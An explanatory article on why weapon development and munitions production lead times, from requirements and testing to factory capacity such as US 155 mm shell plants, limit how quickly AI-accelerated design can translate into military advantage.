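# Defense production and procurement lead times as limits on AI-driven military advantage

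## How a design becomes a fielded weapon, and how the time is counted

In defense procurement, a government decides which weapons its forces need, pays for them, and gets them built and delivered. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) yearly audit for Congress, reports that the costliest US weapon programs expect to take just over 12 years, on average, to get from program start to a first usable version. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to make one part of this work much faster, since an AI system can produce a weapon design or a production plan in hours. How much that helps a military depends on how long the rest of the work takes.

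Forecasters disagree about how soon a better missile designed by one country's AI would matter in a war. Some expect AI, and later the robots it directs, to do so much of the designing, planning and building that weapons output multiplies within a few years. Others expect tests, materials, suppliers and factory construction to keep the pace close to today's, however good the designs become.

### From requirement to trained crew

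Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a cycle that begins when battlefield observations prompt ideas. Researchers then establish the science, engineers design and build prototypes, testers check them, and factories produce the weapon in quantity. Including funding and training, there are roughly nine steps between an idea and a missile that a unit can fire.

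The process normally starts with a requirement, the military's statement of what the weapon must do, such as how far it must fly and what it must hit. A missile that an AI has designed without one ordinarily has no buyer. Writing a requirement takes thought and then a good deal of paperwork, and the quality of the thought depends on reports from the field. Lavelle gives the example of the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War. Its pilots reported poor range and poor performance at altitude, engineers gave it a different engine, and the aircraft became a success.

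Design is almost entirely thinking, and it is the stage where AI can help most. But Lavelle points out that if a design relies on a new material or a new kind of engine, a laboratory has to make it and measure it before anyone can trust a prediction of how it will behave.

Prototypes have to be physically built and tested. Technicians buy material, machine the parts and assemble a handful of missiles, largely by hand. Engineers test the prototype in wind tunnels and heat chambers and then fly it over a test range, analyzing the results between trials. A country has a limited number of ranges. The Pentagon grades technologies on a nine-level readiness scale, and GAO considers most of them mature only from level 7, which requires a prototype that works in realistic conditions. (GAO accepts level 6 for satellites because realistic conditions are hard to arrange in space.) Engineers may use simulation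 to choose which prototype to build, but they can't use it to get a technology to level 7.

Budget and contract paperwork recurs throughout the sequence. A major program passes three formal gates: Milestone A opens technology development, Milestone B opens engineering and manufacturing development, and Milestone C opens production. At each gate the program must meet legal and regulatory conditions, while a separate process decides its funding. A government can abolish paperwork, unlike a wind-tunnel test, but governments have found this difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) describes more than a decade of American reform initiatives. Some analysts credit them with improvements, while others think they achieved little.

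Once it has a contract, the manufacturer must equip a factory and line up suppliers. Most of this work is physical, such as installing machines, making molds and test stands, finding raw material and hiring skilled workers. It also includes qualification, the tests and documents that prove a part, material or factory meets the specification. Some parts, known as long-lead items, take so much longer than the rest that the buyer must order them well ahead. A Congressional Research Service primer describes the "advance procurement" money that programs receive to buy these parts long before the weapon itself.

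Production is physical work. For a missile, workers cast the propellant, wait for it to cure, assemble the sections and inspect the result. Delivery consists of transport and the paperwork by which the military accepts each item. Training comes last and takes people's time, because crews must learn to operate the weapon and mechanics must learn to maintain it. The Pentagon then declares initial capability, the point at which a military unit can first use the new weapon. GAO notes that this usually means some units have the weapon in its minimum useful form. The declaration doesn't show whether there are enough missiles for a war.

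Real programs overlap and repeat these steps. GAO contrasts the Pentagon, which usually sets requirements at the outset and then works through the stages in order, with leading companies, which repeat cycles of design and testing and change the requirements as they learn. Faster design helps more when a company works in cycles, because each cycle includes design work.

### Development time, lead time and production rate

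Public discussion of slow weapons production tends to run together three quantities that respond to different remedies.

Development time runs from the start of a program to initial capability. GAO's 12-year average measures this period, so it excludes earlier work on requirements and most of the mass production that follows. Some programs go much faster. The F-15EX, an updated version of a fighter that first flew in 1972, began on a fast-track procurement route with technologies already at readiness level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

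Lead time is the time from placing an order to receiving the first finished item. Even weapons whose development ended long ago have a lead time. For a Patriot interceptor, a missile that shoots down aircraft and other missiles, it is about 24 months.

Production rate is how many finished items a line delivers in a month or a year. It is separate from lead time, as a hypothetical order shows. A government orders 600 missiles on January 1, 2027, from a line with a 24-month lead time and a rate of 50 a month. The first missile arrives in January 2029 and the last in December 2029. If the manufacturer doubles the rate to 100 a month, the last missile arrives in June 2029, but the first still arrives in January. If the manufacturer instead halves the lead time and keeps the rate at 50, every missile arrives a year earlier.

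The same hypothetical production line, running steadily, has about 1,200 missiles on order or partly built at any moment (50 a month for 24 months). During the first two years of a war, it therefore delivers the missiles the government ordered in the two years before. An improved design that appears on the first day of the war can be included in those deliveries only if the manufacturer can alter missiles already in progress or the government accepts a gap in deliveries while the line changes over.

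### The critical path and Amdahl's law

Many of the steps in building a weapon run in parallel, so the total time is less than the sum of their durations. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets the earliest possible finish. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a guide to program scheduling, defines it as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities.

In another invented example, a missile's solid rocket motor, which burns a cast block of propellant, takes 24 months to arrive. Its seeker, the sensor in the nose that finds and tracks the target, takes 18. Final assembly needs both and lasts three months, so the missile takes 27 months in all. If AI helps the seeker's manufacturer cut its time from 18 months to nine, the missile still takes 27 months, because assembly has to wait for the motor. If instead the motor's time falls from 24 months to 12 and the seeker's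 stays at 18, the total drops by only six months, to 21, because assembly then has to wait for the seeker.

For steps that follow one another, there is a formula. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would bring limited gains because part of every program has to run in sequence. The formula that bears his name gives the overall speed-up S when only part of a process gets faster:

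S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on steps that get faster, and s is how many times faster they get. The remaining share, 1 − p, is the time spent on steps that don't change.

If AI makes 40% of a 12-year program ten times faster, then p is 0.4 and s is 10. The denominator is 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64, so S is about 1.56 and the program takes about 7.7 years. If AI did the same 40% instantly, the program would take 7.2 years, which is less than six months shorter.

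The 40% share is an assumption made for the arithmetic, and the result depends heavily on it. If the share were 80%, a tenfold speed-up would shorten the program to about 3.4 years. Beyond a certain point, then, estimating how much of the schedule AI can speed up is more informative than estimating how capable AI will become.

For a real program, p has to be estimated as a share of calendar time along the critical path, not of engineers' working hours, because a large design team may spend months on work that finishes well before a test range has a free slot. The formula also assumes that the remaining steps take as long as before, but AI could shorten or lengthen them. Better simulation might let a program fly 10 tests instead of 20, in which case part of the testing belongs in p as well. Easier design might also produce so many candidate weapons that each one waits longer for the same few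 ranges.

### What happens to AI during a two-year lead time

AI capability changes much faster than weapons programs do. The best-known measure of this change is the "50%-task-completion time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

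To compute a model's time horizon, METR pays people skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to carry out each task. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

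Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that these horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. A 24-month lead time therefore spans between six and seven doublings. If the trend held, horizons would grow about a hundredfold between a missile order and its first delivery, to roughly 2,700 hours, or 16 months of one person's full-time work.

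The growth rate in that calculation is more certain than the end point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), put the trend over a longer baseline at a slower pace, doubling every six or seven months, which would still allow three or four doublings in 24 months. The same author calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because most human projects of that length involve working with other people and METR's tasks do not.

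Even a reliable forecast of the horizon would not be a forecast of military strength. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained computer work with answers a program can check, and horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. When METR applied its method to tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the physical world. Newer models will have improved on that, but the gap between fields is what matters for a missile factory.

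A 50% success rate is useful for tracking AI progress but is far too low a standard for a fuze. In its January note, METR observes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI takes over, because the remaining failures can require more human labor to fix.

AI models' judgment has also lagged behind their performance on checkable work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an MIT Technology Review account of a trial in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. The newest models did reach "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Choosing what a weapon should do, or deciding whether a failed test calls for a new design, seems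 closer to designing evaluations than to solving a programming exercise with a known answer.

In terms of Amdahl's law, longer task horizons raise s, the speed of the thinking that AI already does. They raise p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, only when AI takes over work that people now do on the critical path, such as planning tests, scheduling suppliers or drafting contracts. Six or seven doublings could plausibly raise p substantially, but they would not by themselves make propellant cure faster.

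A country that leads in AI can also fall behind in weapons if it takes longer than its rival to get from design to delivery. If both countries take equally long, a six-month lead in design eventually becomes a six-month lead in the field. But if the leader finishes its missile design six months early and then needs 36 months to deliver the missile, while its rival needs 24, the rival's missile arrives first by six months. Lavelle similarly concludes that if very capable AI is widespread, victory may go to whichever side turns digital designs into hardware fastest.

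### Software updates

A software update to a weapon already in service avoids most of these steps. It needs no molds, new suppliers or production line, and can be delivered by transferring a file. It still needs testing, including the search for cyber weaknesses that the Pentagon requires of its acquisition programs, and crews need some retraining. In March 2025 the US Secretary of Defense told the services to prefer a dedicated software route for the software components of weapons. Good code written by AI can therefore reach the battlefield sooner in an existing missile than in a new one. It may help the missile's seeker tell a target from a decoy, but hardware, such as the amount of propellant in the motor, still limits what the missile can do.

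Large new software systems can take many years to develop. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and over $7 billion on OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended in late 2025 that the Pentagon cancel it. Part of the trouble, GAO found in 2019, was that the program failed to incorporate user feedback and its list of unresolved problems kept growing.

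## The Pentagon's major weapon programs and their twelve-year average

The Space Force terminated OCX in April 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), and plans to run GPS on an improved version of the old ground system. Few programs go that badly wrong, but many are slow. GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs. The Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion developing and buying these weapons, not counting operation and maintenance.

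Seventy-five of the 104 programs are major defense acquisition programs, the legal category for the costliest weapons and the one with the heaviest review requirements. A program generally enters this category when its expected cost passes $1 billion for research and development or $4.5 billion for procurement. Another 23 programs use the middle tier of acquisition, a procurement route meant to prototype or field a weapon within five years. The remaining six have not formally started.

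### What the average covers

The 12-year average covers only major defense acquisition programs, and only the 60 of 75 that have a published date for initial capability. For the other 15, the date is either not set or classified. Of the 60, 43 have already reached initial capability, taking an average of 132 months. The remaining 17 are expected to take an average of 149 months.

The headline figure seems to describe those 17 programs, since 149 months is 12.4 years. The average for all 60 is about 137 months, or 11.4 years. "Twelve years" is therefore mostly program offices' forecast for weapons they have yet to deliver, and finished programs took about a year less on average.

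GAO measures most major programs from around Milestone B, the approval to begin engineering development, and a few from around the earlier Milestone A. If a program began on the middle tier, GAO measures from its start there. The choice of starting point can change the result by years. The Army designated the XM30, a new infantry fighting vehicle, as a middle-tier program in 2018 but first committed money to it in 2021, and the Pentagon counts the program's five-year limit from 2021.

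The point at which a program counts as finished is also somewhat flexible. The Air Force declared initial capability for its KC-46A tanker in October 2024, although Boeing had not yet delivered the full initial package of 18 aircraft, nine sets of wing refueling pods and two spare engines.

In its 2025 edition, GAO put the average at almost 12 years, 18 months longer than the year before. The 2026 figure is slightly higher. Some of the movement comes from programs joining and leaving the list, so it doesn't mean that every weapon is getting slower. But the average may understate the problem. It leaves out six programs that have yet to set a new date, most of them because of long delays. Canceled programs never reach initial capability, so the 13 years spent on OCX and the seven spent on the M-10 Booker, an Army combat vehicle, will never raise the average. GAO expects the figure to keep rising.

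### Why programs run late

GAO attributes much of the delay to the Pentagon's habit of fixing requirements, cost and schedule before design begins. It says the budget process encourages this because officials have to secure funding years ahead, before they understand what the program will involve, and then commit the money quickly so that another program doesn't get it. The Navy, for example, exercised contract options worth over $3.4 billion for six Constellation-class frigates before completing the ship's basic and functional design. In November 2025, after years of design problems, it cut the planned class from 20 ships to two, both of which remain under review.

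Leading companies reconsider the case for a product at least every six months and drop technologies that aren't ready, while the Pentagon more often waits for them to mature. The Army's replacement for the Stinger, a short-range anti-aircraft missile, has no fully mature critical technologies, and the program office judged some of them less mature than the contractors had reported. GAO has found that moving a technology up one readiness level can take several years.

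Official delivery dates often don't reflect these troubles. Only two major programs formally delayed initial capability by more than about a year in the 2026 assessment, compared with six in 2025. But eight others postponed the tests, production reviews or production decisions that have to come first, without changing the final date. Programs can also protect a date by testing less. The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, a middle-tier program, has cut its planned flight tests from seven to five, and officials say the schedule still has effectively no margin left.

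AI could probably spot an unrealistic schedule quickly by comparing the time allotted for the remaining work with how long similar work took before. It is less clear that anyone would act on the warning, because a program office that admits to a delay invites questions about its budget, and auditors have issued much the same warning for decades.

### Fast-track programs with unready technology

The middle tier was meant to avoid the 12-year process, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies, some as low as readiness level 3 or 4. Eight of those 18 are still in the middle tier, and seven of the eight have technologies that need further development before a unit could use them. In 2025 GAO found that none of the seven former middle-tier programs it examined that had started with immature technology was ready for production or fielding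 when its middle-tier effort ended.

Eleven programs began without identifying their critical technologies, and the XM30 program took seven years to do so. The program to give the B-52 bomber new engines also started on the middle tier, but the Air Force now expects it to take 14 years from that start to reach initial capability. The F-15EX, which began with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years.

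This is a small sample, and the Pentagon may have put its harder projects on the fast route. Still, it's hard to see how a shorter approval process could make an unproven engine or sensor work. GAO recommended that programs meant for rapid delivery start only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The Pentagon agreed, but the recommendation remains open.

### Dividing one missile's schedule

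The Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, also called Dark Eagle, is a ground-launched missile that the Army developed with the Navy. The first battery has four launchers and eight missiles. Public records show what delayed its fielding, but they don't break down how engineers spent the program's early years.

The Army's acquisition chief said of the Dark Eagle hypersonic weapon in September 2023, "We're finding problems" (Judson, 2023, *US Army’s Dark Eagle hypersonic weapon fielding delayed to year’s end*). The Army fixed faults in the launcher and missile and completed a successful end-to-end flight test in the last quarter of 2024, but it then had to build the missiles. Judson (2025), in *US Army’s first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December*, reported that all eight would arrive by the end of 2025, but program officials later told GAO that fielding would not happen before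 the first quarter of 2026. In November 2026, the general in charge of Army munitions said the battery was "fully fielded," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

The main delays to the three planned batteries divide roughly as follows.

| Cause of delay | Time involved | Kind of work | Could faster analysis have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in the launcher and missile | About a year, from the end of 2023 to the successful flight test | Physical testing, with engineering analysis between tests | Some of it |
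| Slow missile production after a pause for testing | At least a year, from the flight test to early 2026 | Mostly physical building | A little |
| Missing or unclear work standards for building missiles | Part of a delay of at least six months to the second battery | Paperwork | Probably most of it |
| Late federal funding for the third battery's launchers | Six months, with no expected effect on fielding | Paperwork and politics | No |

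Better simulation might have exposed some of the faults before testing. But some were quality problems, which arise from how a factory builds a particular part and may not appear in a model of the design. AI could also have shortened the analysis after each test, though there is no public record of how long that analysis took.

The Army and Navy paused production until the missile had flown successfully, which created a bottleneck. They could have kept building, at the risk of having to rework every missile. Finding the faults sooner would have shortened the pause, but workers would still have needed time to build eight missiles, and the contractor kept having problems at its factory.

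The work standards, which are the instructions for building each missile, are the best candidate for AI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* lists "missing, inconsistent, and unclear" work standards among the reasons for the second battery's delay. Language models are good at checking large sets of documents for gaps and contradictions. The program also hired outside consultants to work out how to raise the production rate, and AI could have done part of that job.

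The funding was late because of a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds the government when Congress hasn't passed a budget. The delay postponed a contract by six months, but the program doesn't expect it to postpone fielding, presumably because the launchers were not on the critical path. Using AI to draft the contract faster would not have saved any time.

Even the software depended on hardware. The program delivered fewer software updates than planned, partly because it completed fewer tests and so had fewer chances to find out what needed changing. If programmers had worked faster, they would have spent some of the time they saved waiting for test results.

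Sentinel, the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile, began development in September 2020, exceeded a legal limit on cost growth in January 2024, and was allowed to continue that July. The Air Force now aims to restart development in December 2026. The 35 months between the cost breach and the planned restart have gone largely into new requirements, systems engineering, cost estimates and reviews. The amount of software code barely changed from late 2024 because the team went back to work on the software's requirements.

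If AI had halved those 35 months, it would have saved almost a year and a half of analysis and paperwork. Whether Sentinel would have arrived that much earlier depends on the hardware. Only four of its 15 critical technologies are mature, and several missile components had problems in ground tests. The Air Force plans five launches from an above-ground pad, starting in 2027, before the first launch from a silo in the second quarter of 2030. Officials expect to field Sentinel in the early 2030s.

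The share of a program's time that can be sped up, which is p in Amdahl's law, therefore probably varies a lot between programs. It would be small for Dark Eagle's last two years and large for Sentinel's last three. A Pentagon-wide average wouldn't help much in predicting either one.

### AI in contracting and paperwork

Procurement staff draft requirements and contracts, review suppliers' documents and plan tests. Most of this is reading and writing, and current AI models could do a lot of it. The presidential aircraft program has a typical backlog. By October 2025, the Air Force had approved only seven of its about 80 certification plans, Breaking Defense reports. AI could compare the other plans with the rules and draft corrections much faster than a human reviewer, but an official would still have to take responsibility for declaring the aircraft safe.

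Military targeting gives some idea of the possible gain from AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by a former Army aviation officer, cites an intelligence official's figures for Maven, a system that helps analysts identify targets. Older image-recognition software raised output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. The study gives no comparable measurement for contracting.

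A fiftyfold gain in contracting seems unlikely to bring weapons even twice as soon. Documents spend much of their time in an office waiting for someone to read, approve or fund them. Maven itself shows that higher output can fail to improve results. Steckler notes that the faster targeting in the 2026 Iran war did not bring strategic success.

AI also needs access to a program's data. GAO asked 48 programs about "digital threads," which give staff and users a shared, current record of design and test data. Only seven had or planned one that met GAO's standards. Some programs blamed classified networks, and others had trouble connecting incompatible systems. Steckler reports that an Army manager told an interviewer in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabeled.

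In the short run, AI may do more to replace lost staff than to speed up the work. The Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025, and most programs GAO surveyed reported staffing problems. If a contracting office loses a third of its staff and AI makes the rest 50% more productive, it completes as many contracts as before.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In its November 2025 Acquisition Transformation Strategy, the Pentagon plans to manage related weapons as a portfolio instead of one program at a time, so that an official can move effort between them. It also intends to match testing to the size and type of program, build weapons from replaceable modules, and replace the formal study of alternatives that precedes a new program. For middle-tier programs, it would add plans for maturing technology. Under the strategy, the Pentagon may also create a procurement route to deliver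 linked systems, from sensor to weapon, within 24 months of a request, using products already on sale.

The Pentagon has already abolished its notoriously slow formal process for approving requirements across the services. It has also replaced its program executive offices with "portfolio acquisition executives," who each control a whole group of weapons.

Congress wrote related changes into the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The act requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that the acquisition system provides capabilities "expeditiously" and prioritizes users' needs. It calls for engaging directly with users, experimenting and making repeated improvements. Other provisions support portfolio management, more competition and buying commercial products.

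These reforms address several of the causes the auditors identified, but they are too recent to have changed the 12-year average. Most of the programs in the 2026 assessment began long before the reforms, and a five-year program that started in November 2025 would not finish until 2030.

Other evidence from 2026 is suggestive at best. *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts roughly 5,000 new defense suppliers in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025. Both years ended before the strategy came out, so it can't have caused the increase. A more relevant example is the Air Force's program for cheap cruise missiles, which went from contract to prototype in months. The Air Force wants nearly 27,000 of them over five years, but CSIS reports that the cheaper munitions meant to supplement depleted stocks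 are not yet in production. Budget documents still show manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months for critical munitions, despite new framework agreements with suppliers.

Steckler also sees drawbacks in the reforms. A single portfolio office now has to handle specialist work, such as airworthiness and cybersecurity, that several teams used to share. The old requirements process was slow, but companies could learn from it what to build. Central control also does not guarantee speed. The F-35 fighter program has had a single joint office since 2001 and still ran more than a decade late.

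### Limits of law, habit and physics

Steckler studies why the US military is slow to adopt AI, using autonomous drones as the example, and sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. The evidence comes from interviews, documented cases and Steckler's own service, so it shows how each obstacle works but doesn't measure how many months each one adds.

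Bureaucracy, politics and culture are human arrangements, not laws of nature, and bureaucracy hindered the Replicator program. When the program launched in 2023, the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. The officials Steckler interviewed blamed the services' insistence on existing contracts, a selection committee that may have lacked technical expertise, and split responsibility for the main weapon, the Switchblade drone, with one office managing the aircraft and another its munition.

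Habit can delay change in the military as much as law does. The Army took 12 years to settle on a new fitness test. It also spent more than a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, even though the drones took too long to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the helicopters could. Units began leaving the drones at home, but the Army kept the program until 2025.

A small drone can carry only so much battery and computing hardware, and the best object-recognition models that run on such devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions. Better AI may ease that limit by needing less computing power, but it can't supply a motor that no American factory makes. The law also limits supply, because the US restricts Chinese components in weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in America costs "literally 100 times more" as a result. Dropping the restriction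 would make drones cheaper at once, but it would also leave the US dependent on China for weapons it might need in a war with China.

Testing and training fall somewhere in between. A government can choose how much proof it wants, but flight tests and pilot practice still take time. The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, went from contract to first flight in about a year, between 2012 and 2013, then went through six more years of development and testing before the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019. Steckler also cites RAND's estimate that testing takes 15% of development costs for guided weapons and 21% for fixed-wing aircraft. Its share of development time may be very different.

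In May 2025, the Pentagon cut staff at its central testing office by nearly 74% and the office's budget by 80%. The cuts could remove some paperwork, but they leave fewer people to interpret test results just as AI makes new designs easier to produce.

### Procurement in an emergency

One objection is that most of this delay is voluntary. A country facing defeat could waive its contracting rules, accept more risk and approve funding in days, so peacetime averages would poorly predict how quickly it could use an AI-designed weapon.

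Drones can move through testing and procurement much faster than the 12-year average for major Pentagon weapon programs. Before 2022, Ukraine typically took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. It has since cut that to as little as two weeks. In the US, the small firm SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract for the LUCAS attack drone in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later.

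LUCAS was a favorable case, though. SpektreWorks reverse-engineered it from Iran's Shahed, a cheap drone already proven in war, so there was little need to test the basic idea. The Pentagon also bought it through a program, in place since 2022, for fielding innovative technology. It is unclear how many the company can build. Ukraine's two-week approvals rely on similar conditions, because the drones are cheap and soldiers can stop using one that fails. Discovering a nuclear missile's flaws through use would be unacceptable.

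The mine-resistant vehicles that the Pentagon rushed to troops in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2007 and 2009 are a common example of how urgency can speed up procurement, but they came late. Troops had made urgent requests for them as the threat from roadside bombs grew, and Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of multi-year delays in meeting those requests. Even during a war, the government took years to decide to drop its peacetime habits. A government that waits for an emergency before changing its procurement rules could lose more time than it had gained from an AI lead in design.

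Skipping steps can also cause delays later. The Pentagon awarded the contract for THAAD, a missile defense system, in 1992 and began testing in 1995. After a series of failures, the manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The first system entered service in 2008. More recently, the Army built almost 10,000 augmented-reality headsets for soldiers with little evidence from realistic tests that they were useful. GAO reports that soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than existing equipment, and the headsets are now going into storage.

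Training also takes time, even when the need is urgent. In May 2023, the US agreed to send F-16 fighters, an existing aircraft, to Ukraine, which was already at war. Top Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterward, but the first jets didn't arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

Steckler expects that in a total war, political obstacles would fall first, bureaucratic ones soon after, and those rooted in military culture more slowly. The hardest industrial shortages would remain, because a government order can't produce a part that nobody in the country knows how to make. Ukraine has strong reasons to stop relying on Chinese drone components and has tried for years, but it still depends on them.

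## Shells and missiles for Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US tried to produce more of several weapons that it already knew how to make and that soldiers had used for years. Congress was willing to pay. *Defense Production for Ukraine* (Nicastro, Bowen and colleagues, 2024) reports $45.8 billion in emergency funds to replace what the Pentagon gave Ukraine and to reimburse it for related services and training. Because the designs were already finished, the increase in output gives some idea of how fast production would grow if AI cut design time to zero.

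The parallel with Ukraine is imperfect. A new AI design would have no production line, while some of the weapons sent to Ukraine were so old that their parts were no longer sold. The effort was also only a surge, a temporary rise in military production that doesn't convert the civilian economy. American mobilization in the 1940s went much further.

### Making a 155 mm shell

The 155 mm shell, named for its diameter, is the US Army's standard howitzer round and is used across NATO. The current American version, the M795, is a steel body filled with explosive, with a fuze in the nose and no seeker or motor.

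Most American shell bodies come from Pennsylvania. Hansen (2020), in *Scranton Army Ammunition Plant Manufactures and Ships Large-Caliber Ammunition Metal Parts*, describes the process at one of the plants there. A press forges a steel billet into a tube, which inspectors measure while it is still at about 1,700°F. The tube cools for four hours on an underground conveyor before workers measure it again and machine it. They then reheat the tip to 1,500 degrees in 15 seconds and form the nose in a special press, as Whipple (2024) shows in *Nosing Process at Scranton Army Ammunition Plant*. Heat treatment hardens the steel, and final machining brings the body to its exact dimensions.

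A batch of shells takes a few days to make, according to the local broadcaster WNEP. A plant with steel and working machines can therefore fill a small order quickly. To make many more shells each month, it needs more presses and furnaces, or it must use its existing ones more. By 2020 Scranton had cut the labor of switching a forge press between products from 18–24 hours to 2–4 hours. It had also raised the capacity of its 155 mm line from 12,000 to 15,000 shells a month.

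The shell bodies then go to a second plant, where workers pour in melted explosive and add a small supplementary charge and a lifting plug. Howitzer crews load the propellant separately, behind the shell. The Army plans on four M232 propellant charges per shell, according to an Army supplier chart hosted by NDIA, a defense industry association. At that ratio, 100,000 shells a month require 400,000 propellant charges, along with a fuze and a primer for every shell.

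### A target of 100,000 a month

Before the invasion, US plants made about 14,000 shells a month. Ukraine fired 4,000 to 7,000 a day at its peak, according to *Production Is Deterrence* (2023), a report by the think tank CNAS. At that rate, a year of prewar US production would have lasted 24 to 42 days. The US covered the gap from its own stockpile, sending more than 3 million shells (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

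Russian guns fired 20,000 to 30,000 shells a day at their peak, before rationing cut the rate by 75%. Even the reduced rate was 150,000 to 225,000 shells a month. Firing rates show how much such a war consumes, but they are a poor measure of production because both armies were also emptying old stockpiles. Europe could provide only limited help. CNAS judged in 2023 that Europe's defense industry was in an even worse state than America's.

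American officials repeatedly set optimistic targets for shell production. The Army at one point aimed for 80,000 shells a month by 2025, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief, William LaPlante, later said it was on track for 100,000, according to Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month*. Output doubled in 2023 to more than 28,000 a month. Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* quotes an expectation of 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of 2024. In May 2024 the Army secretary, Christine Wormuth, said the Army was "confident" of reaching 100,000 by the end of the year, according to Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*.

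Output reached about 40,000 that summer and was no higher a year later. The Pentagon's formal deadline for reaching 100,000 was October 2025. Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) relayed a forecast that the Army would miss it by just a few months. In July 2025 the Army moved the deadline to spring 2026, as Minadeo (2025) reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*.

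In March 2026 the plants were making 36,000 shells a month, according to a July report by the Pentagon's inspector general that Altman (2026) describes in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. A year at that rate would yield 432,000 shells, less than half of the predicted million. Donations, foreign sales, training and testing had reduced US stocks by more than 3.6 million shells. Even if the Army fired none in the meantime, replacing them would take over eight years at 36,000 a month, or about three years at 100,000 a month.

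In February, Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief, had told Congress that the Army could make 56,000 shells a month, according to Breaking Defense's *Army official ‘not happy’ as Mesquite facility’s 155mm production lags* (2026). His figure is higher than the inspector general's and may have been an estimate of what the plants could make when everything worked. The inspector general's figure is easier to trust because it comes with numbers for each plant.

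### Presses, explosives and filling plants

*Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports the output of the four plants that were supposed to supply the shell bodies for the 100,000 target.

| Plant | Planned bodies per month | Bodies per month, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
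| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |

Scranton's output in March 2026 was no higher than the capacity it had reported in 2020. The plant was having trouble upgrading its equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, many US ammunition plants date from the Second World War or earlier. An upgrade may therefore mean fitting new machines into old buildings while production continues.

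The new plant at Mesquite did worse. General Dynamics, the contractor at Scranton, got the work without competition in November 2022. It proposed to adapt equipment built for the M107, an older shell slightly shorter and lighter than the M795. Army officials knew the process was unproven, but they expected adapting available machines to be faster than ordering new ones. The company missed its first milestones within seven months. The plant opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not produced any shell bodies that met the specification. By then the Army had spent $469 million on the plant and had ordered work to stop while it and the company tried to resolve the problems.

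Altman, citing Bloomberg, reports that General Dynamics now plans to invest $200 million of its own money in Mesquite, replace the machinery, and produce 20,000 shell bodies a month there. The Army wants another 9,000 a month from other suppliers, which it expects to be available by December 2028. If Scranton and Ingersoll also reach their targets, the total would be 100,000 a month, more than three years after the original deadline.

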